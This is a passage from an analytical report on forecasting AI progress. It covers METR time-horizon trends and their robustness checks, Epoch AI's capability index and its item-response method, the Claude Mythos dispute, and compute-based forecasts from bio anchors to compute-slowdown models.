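METR treats each task's human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide them all by 2.3.

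If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too. On a logarithmic scale, this lowers the trend line without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast date by about 4 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 8 months if it doubles every 7. The choice between those two doubling times changes the date for year-long tasks by two years.

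When METR averages only successful human attempts to estimate how long a task takes, it leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones. The estimated horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

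Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, built into METR's logistic curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found it close to METR's assumption overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is therefore only slightly harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

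This mainly affects the estimates for models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the old and new methods nearly agree, so the starting point of a forecast hardly changes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially. When they estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

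The scores show that METR's trend tracks a real improvement in ability, but forecasting when models will complete month-long tasks also requires knowing how much ability those tasks take. The January tasks went up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between task length and required ability must stay the same for longer ones. If it flattens again, models could go from week-long to year-long tasks very quickly, and if it steepens, the horizon could stall while ability keeps improving at the same rate.

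### The shortage of long tasks

Any set of tasks has a longest one, even though human working time has no maximum. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model completes nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length beyond the data, so the estimate depends largely on the curve's assumed shape.

METR reached this problem in 2026. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed humans on only five of them. The extra tasks helped, but the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 still ran from 170 to 729 minutes, around an estimate of 320. The ends of that interval are about two doublings apart, or more than seven months of progress at the fast rate. The next version, Opus 4.6, solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according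 to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

With so few difficult tasks left, small choices in the analysis have larger effects. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. Such an uneven error affects the trend's slope as well as its level.

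*How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero on tasks of two to four hours because there were only about six such tasks, mostly from cybersecurity contests. With so few tasks, a developer could raise its model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at AI research.

Cost is the main reason for the shortage. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) that the team made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good new tasks are very expensive. Timing people also gets more expensive as tasks get longer. At about four attempts per task, one month-long task would take roughly 670 hours of skilled work. The November 2026 update therefore extends the range mostly with estimated human times, and Faisal notes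 that METR acknowledges this limitation.

### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR compared time horizons across other domains. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, so where AI's horizon is ten times shorter, it reaches the same threshold about a year later at the fast rate, or almost two years later at the slow one.

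The similar trends suggest that the growth isn't peculiar to METR's software tasks. But the critic writing in Transformer replies that the comparison is less independent than it looks, because many of the human times were guesses, the tasks were similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train intensively for all of these benchmarks. Human time also predicts difficulty better in some domains than in others. It had little correlation with AI success on METR's video-understanding tasks, which makes a time horizon hard to interpret there.

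METR's original tasks leave out some of the work involved in AI research. Software can check the answers to METR's tasks, and reinforcement learning has produced its largest gains on tasks that can be checked this way. Training a model to choose a promising research direction is harder because nobody can quickly tell whether the choice was good, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains.

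METR's November update therefore added tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and the staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. METR did rate Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, so a forecaster can't yet say whether models' judgment is one year or ten years behind their coding.

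In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated horizons of about 16 minutes on real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. If the gap stayed constant, a factor of 33 would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 18 months at the fast rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. If that continued, the delay would keep growing.

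The comparison has several weaknesses. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a capability index instead of using METR's direct measurements, and relied on 80% horizons, the less reliable of METR's two figures. Some of the tasks that employees gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a growth rate. Even so, a 33-fold error in the level would be far larger than any ErnestScribbler found by varying the human times. That analysis kept METR's tasks, so it could not test whether they resemble real research.

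## Forecasting from an index of many benchmarks

A capability index combines existing benchmark results in subjects from mathematics to computer use, which avoids the cost of timing people on tasks. Forecasters then extend the trend in the best index score.

### Why combine benchmarks

A single benchmark gives too short a series to forecast from. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and one that is too hard is as uninformative as one that is saturated. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, although GPT-2 was much better. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. Questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply, but only within a narrow range of ability. Spreading the same number of questions over more levels of difficulty covers more models,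 but the results are noisy because each level has few questions.

Joining an old benchmark to a new one gives a longer series, provided that some models have results on both and that models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, which they mostly do. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that one number per model reproduced the scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of much the same data, in which two factors explained most of the variation. The first was general ability, and the second, which Burnham named "Claudiness", was a mix of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Anthropic's Claude models.

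### One scale for models and tests

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-curve σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

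A benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, but it saturates sooner.

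A computer estimates every C, D and α together by searching for the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores. The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. The analyst therefore has to set two values. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

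A small example uses the same two values for two hypothetical models.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (130) | 50% | 10% |
| Model B (150) | 80% | 50% |

Rearranging the formula gives α(C − D) = log(score/(1 − score)), which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1.39 for 80% and −2.20 for 10%. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is 130. Model B is 20 points above that difficulty and scores 80%, so the slope is 1.39/20, or 0.069. By the same reasoning, the hard test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 2.20/20, or 0.11.

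Suppose a third model takes only the hard test and scores 80%. Its capability is 150 + 1.39/0.11, or about 162.6. The formula also predicts that the model would score 91% on the easy test.

The example also shows why saturated tests contribute little. The difference between 98% and 99% on the easy test corresponds to 10 points of capability, compared with 0.4 points for the difference between 50% and 51% on the hard test. A model's score therefore depends mainly on the tests that it partly passes.

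Four scores determine four constants exactly, so the example can't test whether one number per model is enough. A real data set has many more scores than constants, which makes the test possible. Ho and colleagues estimated 253 constants from 1,324 scores.

### The Rosetta Stone index and the ECI

Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They fitted it without release dates or amounts of compute, yet the best scores rose over time in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in August 2025, on a scale where WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, has a difficulty of 0.

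That slope depends on which benchmarks and years are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, 95% of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the slope fell to 0.42. The paper forecasts a gain of about 1.65 units in the three years to October 2028, which would take almost four years at the lower slope.

Developers might also inflate an index by training for particular tests. To check for this, the team compared benchmarks whose results AI companies publicise with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the publicised ones, which is less than three months of progress and could easily be due to chance.

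Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to its *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks. The list keeps changing, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July 2026.

Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so old models' scores can change. Its data to December 2025 put Google's Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but its September 2026 data put GPT-5.2 very slightly ahead. Neither lead was large compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, ran from 159 to 166, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the recent rate.

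### The 2024 break

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new best score between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint and kept the one with the smallest squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

Two lines fit better than one, so Epoch AI used two standard criteria that penalise extra constants. In resampled versions of the data, two lines still scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other. The date and size of the speed-up are much less certain. The 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

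Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising 1.95-fold. They had decided beforehand to count only a doubling as an acceleration, so this fell just short. When they ran their search on artificial data in which the pace never changed, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The two analyses draw on largely the same benchmark results, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. Neither tested a smoothly accelerating curve. Epoch AI later did so in a comparison of eight curves, but couldn't settle on one.

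In September 2026, Epoch AI divided the data by type of model instead of by date. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then their best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The trend line for reasoning models begins almost 5 points above where the line for other models is at that point, so part of the improvement was a single jump, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

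Reasoning may not account for the whole acceleration, though. Among models without reasoning, the best score barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 (126.2) and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 (126.5). It then rose by 11 points in a year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Progress among these models therefore seems to have sped up too, close to the April 2024 break. The evidence is limited, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

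The two accounts imply similar slopes for today. But a forecaster who attributes the current pace to reasoning should expect slower progress once developers have exhausted the gains from that method, while one who sees a broader acceleration has less reason to expect a slowdown.

Epoch AI fitted the reasoning line to models released up to June 2026, so later models provide a small out-of-sample test. No model beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in the next two months, and by mid-August the line was two points above the best score. During September, the line's prediction rose from 165 to 166. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's then-new GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The straight line had predicted well about three months ahead, although a refit had meanwhile raised the score of at least one older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 161 to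 162. For mid-November, the line predicted 168, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.

### How the choice of benchmarks matters

GPT-6 Astra's lead depends on the subject. It scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and Lee gives it a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores is equivalent to five months of progress. A forecaster who thinks a takeoff depends on software skills has good reason to prefer the software score.

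Extrapolating that score doesn't work, however. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI calculates the software version by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating only the models' capabilities. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes every subject's index rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The software version can therefore show that one model is unusually good at coding, but not whether coding is improving faster than mathematics.

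The general index also depends on how test designers group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even with the same questions. They think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, two versions of the index seemed to support different conclusions about whether progress had just sped up with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6.

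Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, called AECI. AECI uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to a third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI*. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's ECI scores.

Todd found that Mythos represented about six months of progress on AECI in two months, or in three if the full release took another month. Epoch AI had not published an ECI score for Mythos, but outsiders estimated it at about 161, close to the trend. Todd's best guess was that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions towards a goal, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the ECI. Todd preferred AECI because agentic coding matters more for starting a feedback loop.

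A reader replied that the two figures came from the same data. Ramez Naam had converted Anthropic's AECI scores into estimated ECI scores to chart Mythos alongside models from OpenAI and Google. If so, the figures disagree because the AECI figure compares Mythos with earlier Claude models and the converted one compares it with the whole industry, not because of the choice of benchmarks.

Epoch AI's published scores fit this explanation. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, about two points below the industry trend. Mythos scored 161, a gain of six points, which takes the industry about five months. Anthropic did it in two months, much as AECI had indicated. But because Anthropic started below the trend, Mythos ended only one or two points above it. Anthropic could therefore have made a leap while the industry's best score rose at its usual pace.

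The estimate of 161 is probably slightly too high. According to Todd, Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and the conversion didn't fully correct for that. This mistake can't explain the jump on AECI itself, because stretching a scale enlarges the past trend and the latest jump by the same factor.

Todd considered four explanations for the leap:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its competitors.
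- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger. An increase like that brings future gains forward but is hard to repeat.
- The model had learned general agentic skills, in which case agentic benchmarks would continue to accelerate.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

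Todd found the first two most plausible and doubted the fourth, because the estimated gains in productivity were too small.

Todd also suggested checking whether the next one or two major models were above the ECI trend. GPT-5.5 Pro, released later in April, was 1.6 points above Epoch AI's line and Claude Fable 5 was 0.5 above, although both models also helped determine the line. After the summer's pause and GPT-6 Astra's return to the line, the ECI shows no lasting acceleration in 2026. This is evidence against an industry-wide feedback loop large enough to triple the pace, but weaker evidence about agentic coding, which the general index doesn't isolate.

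### Choosing a level for takeoff

Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves". The values of 130 and 150 are arbitrary, and the scale has no maximum. A straight line on this scale also never reaches infinity at a finite date, so a forecaster has to take a threshold from another source.

Leading the index doesn't show that a model can replace a researcher. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

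Ho and colleagues offer two ways to interpret a score. One is to compare gains with familiar jumps between models. The gain they forecast by October 2028 is about twice the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5. People's impressions of such jumps are unreliable, though. Many were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the later step was almost twice as large on the index.

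The other way is to convert scores into time horizons. The team fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models that METR had measured and tested it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. The median for individual benchmarks was 0.62, so here the index clearly improved on a typical single test. The conversion is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability, or about every four months at 0.55 units a year. The paper forecasts a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Its formula uses 168-hour weeks, so 17 weeks is about 2,800 hours, or 1.4 working years.

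When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points on the index. GPT-5 had a score of 150 and a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If a forecaster chooses tasks of one working year, or 2,000 hours, to stand for takeoff, the threshold is 9.8 doublings beyond GPT-5. The table shows when the reasoning trend would reach that level.

| ECI points per doubling | ECI for year-long tasks | Date on the trend |
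|---|---|---|
| 4 | 189 | May 2028 |
| 5 | 199 | January 2029 |
| 6 | 209 | September 2029 |

Changing the conversion by one point per doubling moves the date by eight months. GPT-6 Astra's results allow a rough check of the conversion. At 5 points per doubling, its score of 166 implies a horizon of 21 hours, but METR estimated about a working week in its November update. That estimate is closer to 4 points per doubling, although METR's new tasks may account for some of the difference.

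This method can forecast time horizons longer than METR can measure reliably. Todd, for example, used AECI to predict a 40-hour horizon for Mythos when METR's longest task took 30 hours. But the forecaster must still choose a task length to represent takeoff and assume that the relationship between the index and time horizons will stay the same.

A forecaster can instead look for a change in the index's slope. This needs no threshold, but it assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling of the pace two or three months after it began, though with many false alarms. A forecaster who relies on this signal would learn of a takeoff only after it had started.

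## Forecasting from compute and spending

Some forecasters extrapolate what goes into AI systems, mainly compute and money, instead of what the systems can do. These inputs have physical or monetary units, so a tenfold increase means the same in 2026 as in 2012, which is hard to guarantee for points on a capability index. The records are also long. Data on the price of computation go back to the mechanical calculators of the early 1900s, whereas METR's time horizons start in 2019.

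Companies also plan their inputs years ahead, so a forecaster can compare an extrapolated curve with budgets, chip orders and data centres under construction. A forecaster extrapolating benchmark scores has no such plans to check against. But an input trend doesn't show how much input is enough. The forecaster has to get that figure from another source, and much of this method's history consists of attempts to find it.

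### Finding where the lines cross

Forecasters count training compute in operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 10^23 of them in 2020. The quantity to project is effective compute, which also counts the gain from better algorithms:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The forecaster sets the effective compute that a takeoff would require, projects the three factors, and finds the date when their product reaches that amount.

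Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. The easiest unit is therefore the order of magnitude, a factor of ten:

years to wait = orders of magnitude still needed / orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose that spending on the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year, operations per dollar 1.4-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. These rates equal 0.40, 0.15 and 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.02 in total. If the requirement is a million times today's effective compute, or six orders of magnitude more, effective compute reaches it in 5.9 years. Halving spending growth to 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold, delays that to 7.3 years.

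| Assumption | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to gain 6 | Years to gain 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.02 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| Spending growth halved | 0.82 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| Spending flat | 0.62 | 9.6 | 19.3 |
| Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | 0.66 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| Slow algorithms and spending growth halved | 0.46 | 13.1 | 26.1 |

In the starting case, setting the requirement ten times too high makes the forecast only about a year too late. As with time horizons, an error in the growth rate matters more.

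### From running a brain to training a model

The first forecasts of this kind based their estimate of the computing power needed on the human brain. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching a brain would take about 10^13 operations a second, which a $1,000 computer would reach by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), put the figure at 10^16 but expected $1,000 to buy this by about 2020. His date was earlier despite the thousandfold higher requirement because he expected the price of computing to fall at an accelerating rate. He allowed further time for software development and forecast human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045.

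Both calculations concern the computing power needed to run a mind. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how many operations it would take to train one. The lowest estimate was the number a brain performs in its first thirty years, about 10^24 at 10^15 operations a second. The highest was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution. In between were estimates for training a network comparable to the brain, which were higher the further ahead the system had to plan, from seconds to years. Cotra took a weighted average of these anchors and got a median date of about 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, gives the median as 2053.

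Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released in May 2023, based its forecast on scaling laws instead of comparisons with the human brain. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as training compute grows. Epoch AI used them to estimate how much compute a model would need before a judge could no longer tell long passages of its writing from a human's. With Epoch AI's default inputs, the median date for transformative AI was 2036. Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation of past trends, not as its staff's overall view.

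### The dispute over spending growth

Users can change the inputs to the Direct Approach to see how much each one contributes to a disagreement. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, entered predictions from a 2022 tournament. Its 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", who had excellent records on short-term questions, and 89 experts, many of them in fields other than AI.

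| | Epoch AI defaults | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34–91% | 6–20% | 6–11% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |

Spending grows by a factor of 19 to 660 over ten years in Epoch AI's range, and by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 in the superforecasters' range. Hadshar found that this difference in spending growth was the biggest source of the 29-year gap between the medians. The difference in algorithmic progress was nearly as important, and the superforecasters' high figure for it was below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

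The participants had reasons to expect slow growth. Training costs seemed to have stayed around $10 million for several years, Meta and Google were cutting back, and some thought developers would run short of training text. Others pointed to competition between rich companies and to the money AI could earn. The forecasts closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, while Epoch AI drew on later research. Anthropic's total spending on compute has since grown about fourfold a year. That spending covers much more than the largest training run, but its growth is hard to reconcile with a budget growing by a tenth a year.

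The superforecasters didn't accept the model either. With their inputs, it gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, defining it as a year in which world output rises by more than 15%, their median answer was 3.75%. They evidently doubted that enough compute would bring such a change, so agreeing on spending would not have resolved most of the dispute.

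### Letting automation feed back into the inputs

In these models, AI that is nearly good enough has no effect on the date. Tom Davidson's model, set out in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, changed this by combining Cotra's framework with economic models of automation. In his model, AI automates tasks gradually, and each automated task can speed up research on chips and algorithms. Investment also rises as AI becomes more useful.

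Davidson's best guess in his report for Open Philanthropy was that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to perform 20% of them. His model's median time to cross that gap was three years, which implies that effective compute grows about 22-fold a year. If it grew at a constant 3.6-fold a year, roughly the rate Cotra and Davidson expected before the feedback became strong, crossing the gap would take more than seven years. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

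Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the loop to the whole economy. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute automates a larger share of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for each automated task. This raises output, part of which is reinvested in AI. The model therefore generates the spending path, which Cotra had to project separately.

In *GATE*, spending is instead set by an imaginary planner who invests so as to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner foresees the results perfectly. Real investors don't know how much compute full automation would take, and the Epoch AI team expects that uncertainty to lower investment. An optional part of the model allows for it. The model leaves out limits on training data and assumes a fixed set of tasks, although new kinds of work could appear as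 old ones disappear. Users set the compute requirement for full automation themselves, so *GATE* can only show what follows from it.

### What went wrong in the 2020 forecast

By 2026, many forecasters thought Cotra's original median was about twenty years too late, and Cotra had already moved it to 2040 in 2022. The strange-looking anchors were not the main problem. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours or days ahead, barely changes the estimates. Cotra and Davidson also forecast spending and hardware prices fairly accurately.

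The main error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but according to Epoch AI's figures for 2020–2025, it roughly tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that difference. Most of the rest came from physical compute, partly because developers trained their largest models for longer, a factor Cotra and Davidson had left out.

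Cotra's estimate rested mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much compute six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this figure, thinking it probably overstated progress towards general AI because researchers could work directly on such a narrow, well-defined problem. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. Few improvements were left to find in matching AlexNet, which had become easy, but plenty remained on the hardest problems in AI.

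Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress was the input with the least research behind it. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted this at the time, but only in passing, in a complaint about Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper chips. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. That made it overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

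When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date for AGI moved to 2030. Replacing a few inputs was enough to correct the forecast, which supports the model's structure, but Crox made the correction in hindsight. A forecaster who got the same date in 2020 might have found it implausible and lowered some other input. AGI had also not arrived by the time of the retrospective, so nobody has yet tested the model's compute requirement for AGI.

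### What a compute slowdown would do

Growth of this kind costs more every year, and at some point budgets, power supplies or chip factories may not keep up. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what that would do to METR's trend. They start by assuming that the time horizon H depends only on effective training compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. If 1% more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

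growth of H = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt = k·A^(1−b)·E^λ

Here λ is the return to experiments and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, k·E^λ/A^b. It settles down when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so that

growth of A = (λ/b) × growth of E

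If training and experiments keep constant shares of total research compute, then E and C grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting gives

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth of research compute

The time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant. As long as γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues use γ = 0.454 and λ/b = 0.95, which give a multiplier of 0.89, so the two grow at almost the same rate.

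Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same and only the compute differs. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation across 30 results, and for 95% after an adjustment for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They don't consider the evidence decisive because it covers only two families.

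The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because models reach them later, after more years of slower growth. If γ falls as compute grows, as the flattening might suggest, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

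Those dates already look too late. METR estimated in November 2026 that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. If the proportional rule still held, research compute would also be growing about that fast. Anthropic's fourfold growth in compute spending falls well short, even after allowing for cheaper hardware. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, which may explain part of the mismatch, but something other than the quantity of compute has probably sped up too.

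Because only compute limits algorithmic progress in the equations, the derivation also rules out a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which automated researchers improve algorithms without more chips, as Whitfill and colleagues say explicitly. Adding human researchers to the equations changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. But that calculation assumes human staff grow 1.6-fold a year, and automated researchers could multiply much faster.

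### The evidence that algorithms matter more

In December 2026, Anthropic released figures that weaken the case for tracking training compute. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

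This figure is lower than the usual trend implies. Growth of four- to sixfold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 operations in 2020 would put leading models between 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27 by 2026. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the lower figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. But a reply there points out that "most" allows exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

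Kaplan's post also compares models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. A forecaster who followed pretraining alone would have missed most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. Some of that improvement still took compute, because reinforcement learning uses it too.

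Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely. Ho and colleagues, who built the Rosetta Stone index, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5-fold from time horizons, with a 95% range from about twofold to 37-fold. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years.

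| Source | What it measured | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Epoch AI figures used by Crox | Leading models, 2020–2025 | 3.0-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons | 3.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability index | about 6-fold |

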